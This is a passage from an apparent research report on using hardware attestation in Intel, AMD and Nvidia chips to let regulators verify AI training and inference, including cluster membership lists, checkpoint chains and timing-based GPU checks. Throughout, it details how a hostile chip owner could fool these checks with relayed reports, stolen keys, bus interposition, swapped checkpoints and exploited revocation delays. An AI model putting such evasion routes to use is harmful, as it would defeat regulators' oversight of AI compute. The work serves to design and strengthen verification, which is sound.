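CENSUS could match the measurement of Google's start-up firmware, but without the source code it would have had to reverse-engineer the file to find out what it does. Intel's TDX module was similar, because Intel offered no way to rebuild it and compare the result. CENSUS did rebuild another Intel component, the program that signs the processor's reports, and got the expected hash, so reproducible builds are possible for at least some of the software that attestation depends on.

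At WhatsApp, someone had compiled the start-up firmware by hand, and the build system fetched the finished file. Hess and colleagues thought a single Meta engineer could have hidden malicious code in the firmware, and that the company's security staff would probably never have found it. Meta now builds each program from recorded source code or checks it against a recorded hash. This gives Meta better control over its own engineers, but outsiders still cannot rebuild the complete system.

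Google's log was even harder for outsiders to use, because auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify the software. NCC Group's staff lacked permission to view some of the crash settings, and Google showed them over a shared screen that a deliberate crash left no copy of the memory. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and the programs in future releases.

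### Withdrawing permission

A regulator may need to stop a system it has already approved. CENSUS compared two ways of protecting an enclave's stored data, and only the first allows this. In the first, the machine requests its key from a key server each time it starts, using the key release described earlier. The server can withhold the key at any time, although a network failure also stops an honest user. In the second, the virtual machine creates its own key and ties it to its measurements. It can then start without a network connection, but nobody outside can revoke the key, even after discovering that an attacker has compromised the machine.

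A company that wanted to keep running a forbidden model would prefer the second method. With the first, a regulator that controlled the key server could withhold the key the next time a machine started, but a machine already running would continue. AIGovTool avoided this delay by requiring permission before every query.

WhatsApp's approvals originally had no expiry date, so the app could have accepted an old build with a known flaw indefinitely. Approvals of virtual-machine software now expire after three weeks. A regulator could use the same mechanism to make a company renew its permission regularly, if each renewal required the regulator's signature.

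### Reliance on the makers' services

CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore sign an altered report, and the certificates would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a government that distrusts Intel could not rule it out by checking signatures.

Users may also depend on Intel's verification service. A user who accepts its token without comparing it with the processor's original report trusts the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS encountered a bug during testing and reported it to Intel. It considered the bug accidental but cites it as evidence that the risk is real.

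At the time, Intel's combined check of processor and GPU did not work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS connected the two checks itself. The processor's report contained the hash of the server's security certificate. The user's program confirmed that hash and then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection secured by the same certificate. This tied the GPU's result to the server that had passed the first check. But the server chose the random number for the GPU's report, so the user relied on the server's code to prevent an old report from being replayed.

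### What the auditors assumed about the chips

Almost all the faults were in the software around the enclave, partly because the auditors looked there. Trail of Bits excluded the chip makers' firmware and attempted no physical attacks, and NCC Group excluded AMD's whole confidential-computing platform. CENSUS did not report trying to extract a key or forge an attestation report. The auditors found no chip faults, but this is weak evidence that the chips would resist an attacker, especially one who physically has them.

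The software faults are stronger evidence, because they show that an operator might not need to attack the chip. Someone who controlled a WhatsApp host could have exploited the unmeasured configuration disk with ordinary administrator access. A company trying to deceive a regulator would probably look for a fault like this before paying a laboratory to open a processor.

The governance pilots could have afforded a similar audit. Trail of Bits' main review took six consultants an average of two weeks each, and a pilot with fewer components might need less. Meta and Google paid for the audits of their own services and had the auditors focus on protecting users' data. A regulator would instead have to commission its own audit to find out whether the company could make the system produce a false report. NCC Group's review of Google would not have answered that question, because NCC Group accepted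 that Google as a whole could defeat the protection.

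## From one server to a training cluster

The services that the outside auditors examined answer each request on one machine or a handful. Companies train their largest models on thousands of machines over several weeks, so checking compliance with a rule about training requires evidence of both what each machine ran and how the machines worked together. Nvidia's released products can attest a server with eight GPUs. Attestation of larger systems is mostly still at the stage of announcements and proposals.

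### How many GPUs one enclave can hold

Published sources disagree about whether the protected mode can cover more than one GPU. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey that rates 20 governance mechanisms by technical readiness, Ansari (2026) writes that GPU confidential computing does not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Intel's documentation, dated two months later, lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, with up to eight GPUs in one request.

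Intel's account is up to date. Ansari took the statement from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, which said Nvidia had suggested adding multi-GPU support in its next generation of chips. By August 2025, eight months before the survey, Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described eight-GPU modes for Hopper and Blackwell. Google Cloud's programming interface has a report type for eight Hopper GPUs and their four switches, and Pour Demain ran its evaluation in an enclave of eight H200s. Ansari's broader point still holds because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs, far more than eight.

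| Unit | GPUs in one enclave | Traffic between GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Hopper or Blackwell GPU | 1 | None | Released product |
| Hopper server | 8 | Not encrypted | Released product |
| Blackwell server | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Released product, outside benchmark |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | Nvidia's announcements |
| Training cluster | Many enclaves joined together | Depends on the design | Proposals |

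Intel's token for several GPUs gives one overall pass or fail and separate claims for each GPU. In the sample token, the GPUs have different device numbers and sign the same random number, but no field records which of them are connected. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a fuller check. It covers the GPUs and the NVSwitches (the chips that route data between them), then confirms that the topology, or pattern of connections, matches the expected one. A verifier can therefore already get evidence of which GPUs are connected within a single Hopper server.

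### The links between GPUs

GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. Nvidia's stricter security model for Hopper treats NVLink as untrusted, so a GPU has to encrypt everything it sends to another GPU. The encryption runs through the GPU's copy engine, which slows some workloads. Nvidia therefore introduced Protected PCIe, a mode that still encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU but treats NVLink as trusted and leaves the data on it unencrypted. It works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four switches, and all eight GPUs must belong to the same confidential virtual machine.

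A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, confirms that a physical attacker could obtain this data, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary link, may be hard to find. A regulator checking a training run would worry more about altered data than stolen data. Unencrypted NVLink traffic presumably lacks the tags that reveal altered messages on the link between the CPU and GPUs. If so, someone who managed to insert a device into the NVLink connection could change the numbers that GPUs exchange without invalidating the attestation.

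Blackwell closes this gap for up to eight GPUs. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on the forum, Blackwell's NVLink has dedicated encryption circuits that run at close to full speed.

### What the encryption costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured that overhead in June 2026 on one server with Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs both times.

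The slowdown was small for answering prompts. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3 per cent of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent on four when generating answers of 2,048 tokens. In a separate series of single runs, the loss rose from 1.1 per cent at that length to 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens. GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

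Training was more expensive.

| Model | Number format | Step time, protection off | Step time, protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion, mixture of experts | Not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown in training as 10 to 13 per cent, which leaves out the 8-bit result, and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their measurements make that explanation doubtful. They say the exchanges used in training lose about 10 per cent of their speed, but their figures for the main type show a fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, or 16 per cent. At the lower speed, communication takes 19 per cent longer. The GPUs would have to spend about 70 per cent of each step communicating for this to slow training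 by 13 per cent, and even constant communication would not slow it by 24 per cent. With encryption, small messages between GPUs took about four times as long and instructions from the processor also took longer to send, so these delays probably contributed.

The 8-bit figure is a poor guide in any case. The 8-bit job was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, which suggests that it was badly tuned. Asad and Grunseid, however, argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step and so increases the share of time spent on communication.

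A slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent would add six or seven days to a 54-day training run. A company might accept that delay if a regulator required it. The estimate covers only the slowdown inside a server, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, start-up or traffic between servers. They also assumed that the protected mode was secure.

### Nvidia's claim for a whole rack

Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that operates as one machine, provides the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Nvidia describes a single security domain containing 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them.

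Nvidia already sold a 72-GPU rack in the Blackwell generation, but it paired the GPUs with its Grace processor. Nvidia's comparison of Grace and Vera lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and as supported for Vera. Since a GPU enclave needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor, this probably explains why Blackwell supports confidential computing only in servers with Intel or AMD processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia credited the Vera processor in a briefing with making the rack-scale enclave possible.

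Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. The list covers the technology in general, so it does not show that any of them runs a 72-GPU enclave. Asad and Grunseid's results do not apply to such an enclave, because they tested only eight GPUs, of an older model.

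In the abstract of a conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a "multi-node solution" for Vera Rubin but call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. They report that suppliers implement attestation inconsistently and that standards for attestation policies have gaps. Even a fully attested rack would be a small part of a training cluster, since a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would fill 228 such racks.

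### Moving data between servers

None of the demonstrations described so far trained a model across several attested servers. The largest protected training jobs with a stated size, run by Asad and Grunseid, used eight GPUs in one server. Companies may have run larger ones without publishing them.

One obstacle is the network. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the contents to another server, a technique called remote direct memory access. Asad and Grunseid write that the protected mode blocks this. The data must travel from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU.

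The encrypted connection between processor and GPU becomes the bottleneck. It carried about 10 gigabytes per second in the main tests and only 3.5 in another. Using more processor threads did not help, because a single processor core handles the encryption for each GPU. If each GPU had to send 10 gigabytes to other servers in every training step, a 400-gigabit-per-second network card could carry that in 0.2 seconds, but the encrypted connection would need one second, or nearly three at the lower speed. Some of this delay would disappear if the GPUs could compute during the transfer, though probably not all.

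Nvidia plans to replace the bounce buffer with an encrypted link, which could restore direct transfers if the network card also supports it. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and drivers for this were not yet available on their system.

Traffic between servers also needs protection. According to Tech Edition, Nvidia offers network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second for Vera Rubin racks. This would stop an outsider who taps the cables from reading the traffic. Its value to a regulator who distrusts the chip owner would depend on who controls the encryption keys and whether attestation covers the software that uses them.

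### Why valid reports do not add up to one run

An attestation report describes one server at one moment and contains nothing about the other servers in a cluster. Suppose a company declares a training run on 2,048 servers, and the regulator receives a valid report from each, showing genuine hardware running the approved training program. The servers may have trained the declared model together, or they may have formed two groups of 1,024, one of which trained a second, undeclared model. Some may have sat idle after sending their reports.

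A company could also relay reports. When the regulator challenges a server that runs unapproved software, that server could forward the challenge to a spare server with approved software and return the spare's answer. The regulator would then receive a report with a genuine signature, but about the wrong machine. Nertney and Gilson list relay and substitution attacks among the unsolved problems, and say that preventing them requires binding separate components into one trusted system.

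A training cluster could use the following procedure to bind its servers to a run.

1. The company and the regulator agree on a policy that fixes the hashes of the training program, its settings, the data and the starting weights. They load it into a coordinator, a program that runs in its own attested enclave and gives the run a unique number.

2. Each server creates a new key pair inside its enclave. It places the public key and the run number in the part of the processor's report that software may fill.

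3. The coordinator verifies the report, checks that none of the GPUs already belongs to another server in the run, and adds the public key to a signed list of members.

4. Members exchange training data only over encrypted connections with other keys on the list.

5. When a server fails, the coordinator removes its key, admits a replacement and issues a new numbered list.

This defeats the relay because the report contains the spare server's public key, and the unapproved server doesn't have the matching private key. It also prevents one server from joining two runs at once, if a single coordinator keeps the lists for both and the training program exits when its membership ends. As with the hashing loader, the regulator has to read the coordinator's source code before relying on its list. The list cannot reveal a separate cluster that the company never declared.

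*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) shows how the admission step could work on a small scale. An attestation service in its own enclave first checks the virtual machine and the GPU, then issues a key for signing later measurements. A component inside the virtual machine hashes the AI program and signs the result. The service releases the decryption keys only if that hash satisfies the owner's policy, so even an administrator who can log in to the virtual machine should be unable to obtain those keys.

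Schambach and colleagues tested this with a model that answered prompts on one server with one H200, so they had no list of members to maintain. Their additions caused no measurable delay, but the underlying protected mode reduced throughput by 35 to 63 per cent, far more than in most of the other tests. Much of that loss may come from the software, as it did in Asad and Grunseid's tests on a single GPU.

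### A worked example: eight interruptions a day

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models indicates how often a membership list might change. Meta trained the largest model on up to 16,384 H100s, or 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. It counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Some interruptions require a replacement server, and others only a restart. In an attested run, the coordinator might have to readmit servers after either kind.

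The time spent on attestation depends on how many servers have to attest after each interruption. The *OpenPcc* prototype took 3.3 seconds to obtain a token from a cold start on a server with one GPU. If only one replacement server attested each time, attestation would take less than half a minute a day. Checking eight GPUs would take somewhat longer.

If a restart gave all 2,048 servers new keys, the coordinator would need about 15,900 reports a day. Checking them one after another at two seconds each would take 68 minutes per restart, or nearly nine hours a day. A verifier that checked them in parallel could finish each round in seconds, but it would need enough capacity for short bursts of thousands of requests.

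The cluster would also need a verifier that rarely fails. If the verifier relied on Nvidia's service, as Intel's combined check normally does, an outage during a restart could delay the whole cluster, and each hour of delay would waste 16,384 GPU-hours. A local verifier would make such delays less likely.

An operator facing such a delay would want to restart first and attest afterwards. The policy should specify whether that is allowed and for how long, because an unapproved server could contribute to the model in the meantime. The policy could also require the coordinator to discard any work done before the missing reports arrived.

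### Linking the checkpoints

After an interruption, the cluster resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the rest of the training state. Checkpoints usually sit in storage outside the enclaves. A company could replace one with a version it had trained further on forbidden data and then resume the attested run, and every server would still produce a valid report.

To detect this, the enclaves can hash each checkpoint when they save it and again when they load it. A signed record for each stretch of training then lists the checkpoint loaded, the data used, the membership list, the measurement of the training program and the checkpoint saved. EQTY's lineage graph links the steps of a computation in a similar way. The hashes in this example are invented.

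| Record | Checkpoint loaded | Data | Members | Checkpoint saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00a7 | d101 | List 1 | 3fc2 |
| 2 | 3fc2 | d102 | List 1 | 91be |
| 3 | 91be | d103 | List 2 | 6d05 |
| 4 | c4e8 | d104 | List 3 | a77f |

Records 1 to 3 form a chain, since each starts from the checkpoint the previous one saved. Record 4 starts from c4e8, which no earlier record produced. The company may have lost a record, or it may have changed the model between records 3 and 4. In either case, the regulator cannot trace the final model, a77f, back to the declared data. If the chain were complete, the regulator could compare the hash of the final weights with the weight hash that the company's servers report when the public uses the model. The last record would need a separate hash for the weights, because the checkpoint also contains other data.

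Crashes complicate the chain. If the cluster crashes an hour after loading checkpoint 3fc2 and has to load it again, two stretches of training begin from the same checkpoint. A company that secretly trained two models from 3fc2 would produce the same pattern and could claim that one of the stretches had ended in a crash. The coordinator could limit this by registering every load and save in an append-only log, where a stretch that really ended in a crash would have no saved checkpoint. The enclaves would also have to encrypt every checkpoint, so that an unregistered copy was useless outside the run.

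Checkpoints are too large for one server to hash quickly. A model with 400 billion parameters and 14 bytes of training state per parameter has a 5.6-terabyte checkpoint. With 2,048 servers, each can hash its own part of about 2.7 gigabytes. The coordinator can then combine the results in a hash tree like the one in a transparency log.

Another way to check a chain is to repeat parts of the training. Ansari describes a method by Jia and colleagues in which the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of these copies and checks whether the resulting weights agree. Shavit proposed that firmware on the chips could save hashes of the weights automatically, and that both parties could run the checks on a neutral cluster they trust. Repeating the training tests the developer's account without relying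 on signatures from the original servers. But the neutral cluster needs the weights and data, and repeating the same training can produce slightly different weights, so the parties must agree on how much difference to accept.

The computing needed limits how much of a training run a verifier can repeat. A 54-day run contains 432 three-hour stretches. Repeating 20 of them takes as much computing as 60 hours on the original cluster, or nearly 5 per cent of the whole run. If the company falsified five stretches, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 21 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Ansari rates these methods as still needing research and development.

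### Proving which GPUs are connected

Nvidia's topology check covers the inside of a Hopper server. Between servers, the membership list identifies the machines the training program will accept, but not their locations or connection speeds. Timing could add some evidence, as it can for a chip's location. If two enclaves complete a fresh authenticated exchange within 50 microseconds, they are at most five kilometres apart. That would support a claim that they are in the same data centre, but not that they trained the same model.

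The topology certificate in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes the layout inside a single GPU, not the connections between GPUs. A small program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory, and the pattern of these times can serve as a fingerprint. This method needs neither the protected mode nor a key from Nvidia.

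On one consumer GPU, the pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use. The method also distinguished that GPU perfectly from another, but the second was a different model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research as evidence that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They could also recognise a B200 by its two halves, because accessing memory on the other half took 30 extra clock cycles. Network timing placed that chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed location.

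Such a fingerprint could help a coordinator notice that someone had swapped a GPU that cannot sign reports. Alpay and Alpay recommend the method for cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof. No key in the chip signs the measurements, so a host might be able to save one GPU's pattern and present it as another's.

Other proposals would restrict connections in hardware instead of recording them. In the "Fixed Set" design by Kulp and colleagues, which Ansari summarises, a chip could communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. A related proposal would limit traffic outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second. A verifier who trusted the restriction would know the largest group that could train at full speed, without checking a membership list after every failure. Nvidia's current GPUs don't have such a restriction, and Ansari rates it as speculative.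 Newer training methods that need much less communication may also make it less effective. Startups have already used these methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

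## What no pilot tested against a hostile chip owner

Every pilot depended on chips signing only true reports, as would the membership lists and checkpoint records proposed for training clusters. In the 2024 test and the Gemini pilot, large cloud companies owned the chips, and no participant reports trying to make the hardware sign something false. A hostile owner could keep a machine for five years, practise attacks on spares and wait for someone to publish a new flaw. The makers did not design their products to withstand such an owner, and their own documents describe the limits of the protection.

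### What the makers promise

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of attacker. The table adds who would fill each role if a regulator used attestation to check an AI company.

| Attacker | Do the makers claim protection? | Who this would be |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Yes | Usually nobody |
| An administrator who controls the host's software | Yes | The company's own engineers |
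| Someone with physical access to the server | Nvidia, against basic attacks only; AMD and Intel, no | The company that owns the data centre |
| The chip's manufacturer, its suppliers or a state that can coerce them | No | Nvidia, Intel, AMD or a government |

Nvidia alone cannot keep its promise about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the goal that a device attached to the server's internal connections, including the connection to the processor's memory, cannot leak data or code. But the processor's maker has to protect the memory connection, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

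Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's threat model excludes attacks that open the GPU's package, because Nvidia considers them highly impractical. This is why the GPU blocks outside access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it. The assumption that nobody will open the package is reasonable for an intruder with an hour in someone else's data centre, but weaker for a company that owns thousands of GPUs and can afford to ruin some of them.

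The makers also promise only limited protection against side channels. In protected mode, the GPU disables its debugging port and gives the server's remote-maintenance controller only anonymous data about the card's health. ANSSI notes that processor makers do not claim to prevent some leaks, such as those from memory access patterns. These leaks mainly threaten secrets, so a regulator who only wants a true report can tolerate many of them unless they expose a signing key or a set of test questions.

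Denial of service is out of scope too. A cloud customer loses some time when a machine goes down, but for a regulator the outage is a gap in the evidence. If a rule tolerates missing reports for 1 per cent of the time, to allow for honest faults, a company with 10,000 GPUs could leave 876,000 GPU-hours of use unreported each year. That is as much as Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs provides in a little over two days. A rule therefore needs to limit the total missing time across all of a company's chips, as well as the length of each outage.

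ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough even against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. One reason is that most operating systems were written on the assumption that their hardware is trustworthy. ANSSI adds that researchers have regularly circumvented these protections over the past ten years, and that none of the main processor platforms has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products.

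A draft from NIST, the American standards institute, is more favourable. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), one of whom works for Intel, describe an effective way to protect data that an AI model processes in the cloud. Their prototype decrypts a model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud and runs it on sample health data, without a GPU. But they qualify the claim, saying that secrets stay inside the enclave "under normal operation" and that protection from the host's software requires a machine with current patches that has passed attestation.

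The two documents address different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. Both agencies think an enclave helps reduce the risk when a hospital moves its records to a reputable cloud company. But a regulator checking a company with a motive to lie can't assume normal operation.

### Five assumptions behind a signed report

Attestation supports claims about the chip, the software and the model. Each claim depends on some of the following assumptions.

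| Assumption that fails | Chip claim | Software claim | Model claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's key is secret | Fails | Fails for the GPU's firmware | The weight hash holds, but the GPU may be fake |
| The processor's report is genuine | Holds | Fails for the virtual machine | Fails |
| The processor and GPU work together | A genuine GPU exists, perhaps in another server | May describe two different servers | The weight hash holds, but not the evidence of where the model ran |
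| Firmware is current and revocation works | Fails if a flaw exposes the GPU's key | Fails for the flawed part | Fails if the flaw is on the processor's side |
| The makers sign honestly | Fails if Nvidia lies | Fails for the lying maker's part | Fails if the processor's maker lies |

An owner who obtained a GPU's identity key could use any computer to sign reports as that GPU. The reports would no longer show that the chip took part, that its firmware was genuine or that the protected mode was on. The processor would still correctly report the loader and the hash of the weights the loader read, but those weights would go to a device wrongly accepted as a protected GPU. That device could return answers from another model, so the regulator would not know what had produced the answers.

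A register of declared chips would limit what an owner could fake with a stolen key. If the verifier accepts each device number from only one declared server, an owner with one stolen key can fake only one GPU at a time. Faking a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would take thousands of keys. But one key would be enough to misrepresent a small model that runs on a single GPU.

The processor's report matters more because it contains the virtual machine's measurement and the weight hash. Research published in 2025 used physical access to undermine the attestation of current server processors, as Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes in general terms. AMD plans no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protection.

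GPU attestation therefore needs more than a sound GPU key. If a hostile owner holds the server, a valid token still supports the chip claim and the claim about the GPU's firmware, but it doesn't prove which driver, loader or policy was in force, or which model the loader read. This doesn't make the pilots' results false, since nobody has suggested that the cloud companies tampered with their own machines. But the Gemini pilot, announced ten months after the two makers' notices, had no technical protection against tampering by Google.

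Even if the processor and GPU both sign accurate reports, they may be in different machines. A shared random number does not rule this out, because an owner can pass the same number to a processor in one server and a GPU in another. At present, software inside the virtual machine has to link the two chips by agreeing on keys with the GPU and checking that GPU's report. The verifier relies on the processor's measurement to confirm that the right software did this, so if the processor's report is false, the verifier also loses its evidence that the two chips work together.

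The encrypted link that Nvidia plans for Blackwell would move part of this job into hardware. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the link uses a protocol that extends the processor's enclave to include the GPU once the two have established trust. In the meantime, a pilot could test the existing arrangement without attacking a chip, by giving the verifier a processor report from one server and a GPU report from another, both with the right random number, and checking whether the verifier issues a valid token.

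Out-of-date firmware may have a flaw that lets someone alter the running software or learn a key. ANSSI advises cloud providers to install fixes as soon as they are available, and users to check the firmware version in each report. This advice works when the provider wants to be secure. A hostile owner would rather keep the flaw, so the regulator has to set a deadline after which it rejects the old version. Honest companies need time to update thousands of machines, so a dishonest one can use the flaw until the deadline.

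Revocation has a similar weakness, because someone has to find out that a key has leaked, and an owner who extracted it would keep quiet. Nvidia requires its customers to tell their users promptly when it revokes an attestation result, and to publish how often they store results for reuse, but in governance that customer may be the company under inspection. If the company stores results for 24 hours, a revoked GPU can keep passing attestation for up to a day. The regulator should therefore ask Nvidia directly whether a GPU has been revoked. A pilot could have measured the delay by having Nvidia revoke a test GPU's certificate and timing how long each party's software went on accepting it.

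If every GPU of one model had the same flaw, the regulator would have to accept doubtful reports from those GPUs or do without any until companies bought new chips. The certificate chain that Gu and colleagues describe includes a certificate for the GPU model. Revoking it would presumably invalidate the reports of every honest owner of that model along with those of the dishonest ones. Nvidia could not replace the identity keys with an update because they are in fuses.

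The last assumption is that the makers themselves can be trusted. Nvidia could certify a key that sits in an ordinary computer, and so vouch for a GPU that doesn't exist. It could also list the hash of altered firmware as correct. It could not falsify the measurement of the virtual machine without help from the processor's maker, which has similar power over the rest of the evidence. In the NIST prototype, Intel designed the processor, runs the verification service and supplies the program that controls the release of the model's key, although a separate key store can apply its own rules.

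Neither company has an obvious reason to lie for a customer. But ANSSI puts attackers who can coerce suppliers in the same category as the manufacturer, and a government that distrusts the country the chips come from would not want to assume that the companies will tell the truth.

### Keeping the owner away from the hardware

A regulator's equivalent of the dedicated hardware that ANSSI recommends would be a data centre guarded by its own staff or a neutral party, where the company could use the machines but not touch them unsupervised. This would make the processor's report much more credible. However, the company would have to let others guard a building that holds its most valuable weights, and its technicians could work only under supervision. The guards would also protect only the sites the company had declared.

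Tamper-evident enclosures would need fewer people. A seal or sensor on the case records that someone has opened it, and an inspector checks it later. It doesn't stop an owner from opening the case, and it can't show what happened before it was installed. Repairs would constantly complicate inspections. If one in ten of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run had required opening a server, technicians would have broken about 42 seals for legitimate reasons, and an inspector would have had to check each repair or accept the company's explanation.

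Inspectors can also open a sample of the servers and compare them with photographs and parts lists, much as Apple does before putting its own servers into service. Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If a company has altered 20 of its 2,048 servers, inspecting 100 at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if it has altered only one, the chance is about 5 per cent. The company may also have restored the altered servers before the inspection, since it no longer needs them once it has copied a key. Inspection should therefore start when the chips arrive and continue for as long as their reports count as evidence.

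### Replacing keys and adding signers

Key rotation means replacing keys regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Nvidia's GPUs already do this for the attestation key, which changes at every full reset. Rotation helps only if the verifier rejects the old keys, which it could do by requiring a reset every week and refusing any attestation key used the week before. But the identity key can't change during the chip's life, and someone who holds it can certify as many new attestation keys as they like.

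A regulator could add its own key above the maker's. After each inspection, it would sign certificates for the chips it had examined, valid for perhaps three months. A key stolen from an unregistered chip would then be useless, and a company that refused the next inspection would lose its certificates. The regulator still couldn't detect a key copied from a registered chip between inspections.

Another proposal is to rely on several independent roots of trust, so that a false report would require the keys of more than one maker. In current GPU attestation, Nvidia and either Intel or AMD both sign, but they sign different facts. Nvidia's signature covers the GPU and its firmware, and the processor maker's covers the virtual machine, so neither signature can be used to detect a false statement in the other. Involving a second maker in this way increases the number of companies that the regulator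 has to trust.

Real redundancy would require two chips from different makers to measure the same software and both sign the result. Apple's design for Google's servers has a similar requirement for its most sensitive components. This arrangement would protect better against a dishonest maker than against a hostile owner, who has both chips and can attack each in turn.

### Checks that don't use the maker's key

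All of these measures rely on a key inside a chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined a method that needs no such key. A challenger sends the GPU a fresh task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. The task is so demanding that a CPU, a weaker GPU or a GPU busy with other work should return the answer late. Their hardest case assumes that neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. They tested four kinds of task on an H100 and on the T4, an older and much smaller Nvidia GPU.

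| Task | What the GPU does | What it tests | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Searches for an input whose hash falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
| Delay function | Squares a large number over and over, each step needing the last | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic | H100 |
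| Memory test | Hashes a large block of random data | Whether the block is still in the GPU's memory | H100 |

For the first three tasks, they ran language models on the same GPU and recorded the delay. Larger models generally caused longer delays. On the T4, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model slowed the hash puzzle more than a 1.1-billion-parameter model did. The tasks can therefore show that a GPU is doing other work.

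The hash puzzle is slow to give a reliable answer because each search depends heavily on luck. Its solving times follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation equals their mean. Averaging 20 puzzles, about the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, leaves a standard error of 22 per cent, which is too large to reveal that an owner has diverted a tenth of the GPU's capacity. Detecting that would take around 400 puzzles. The delay function's timing is much more regular because its number of steps is fixed.

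In the matrix puzzle, the challenger can check the GPU's answer without repeating the full calculation. It picks a random list of zeros and ones and multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first. It also multiplies the original list by the product that the GPU returned. If the product is correct, the two results agree. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round of this check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. With matrices of this size, five rounds need about 2,200 times fewer multiplications than the original calculation. Because a GPU rounds its results, the challenger has to accept small differences or use exact whole-number arithmetic.

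The memory test is the most promising of the four for governance. The challenger fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress. It then sends a new random number at unpredictable moments, at most two minutes apart, and the GPU must return a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection.

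In 550 measurements on an H100, moving the data added more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of times did not overlap. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, the GPU ran out of memory, part of the block spilled into the server's memory, and the responses came late. The difference remained clear when they ran the test over a network, and also when they let the GPU touch the data in advance to speed up its response. The researchers deliberately produced the violation their method was meant to catch, which the participants in the pilots did not do.

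The test uses little power and hardly slows a model that fits in the remaining memory. But it leaves only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes free, enough for about 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The other three tasks leave more memory free, but they use extra power and noticeably slow legitimate work.

Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for when an answer counts as late, or measure how often the method would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one. If 10,000 GPUs were each tested once a minute on average, they would produce 14.4 million answers a day. If one honest answer in 1,000 came late because of network delays, the regulator would receive 14,400 false alarms a day. It would have to ignore single late answers and act only on repeated ones, which would give an owner some room to cheat.

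The method also can't identify an individual chip. The researchers propose adding a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, but these are the same for every GPU of one model, so an owner could use a spare H100 to answer for one that was busy training. Monfared and colleagues accept this in their threat model. A regulator couldn't accept it unless it challenged all the declared GPUs at once. To answer 1,000 simultaneous memory tests on time, the owner would need the block in the memory of 1,000 GPUs, although it could have another 50 that it never declared.

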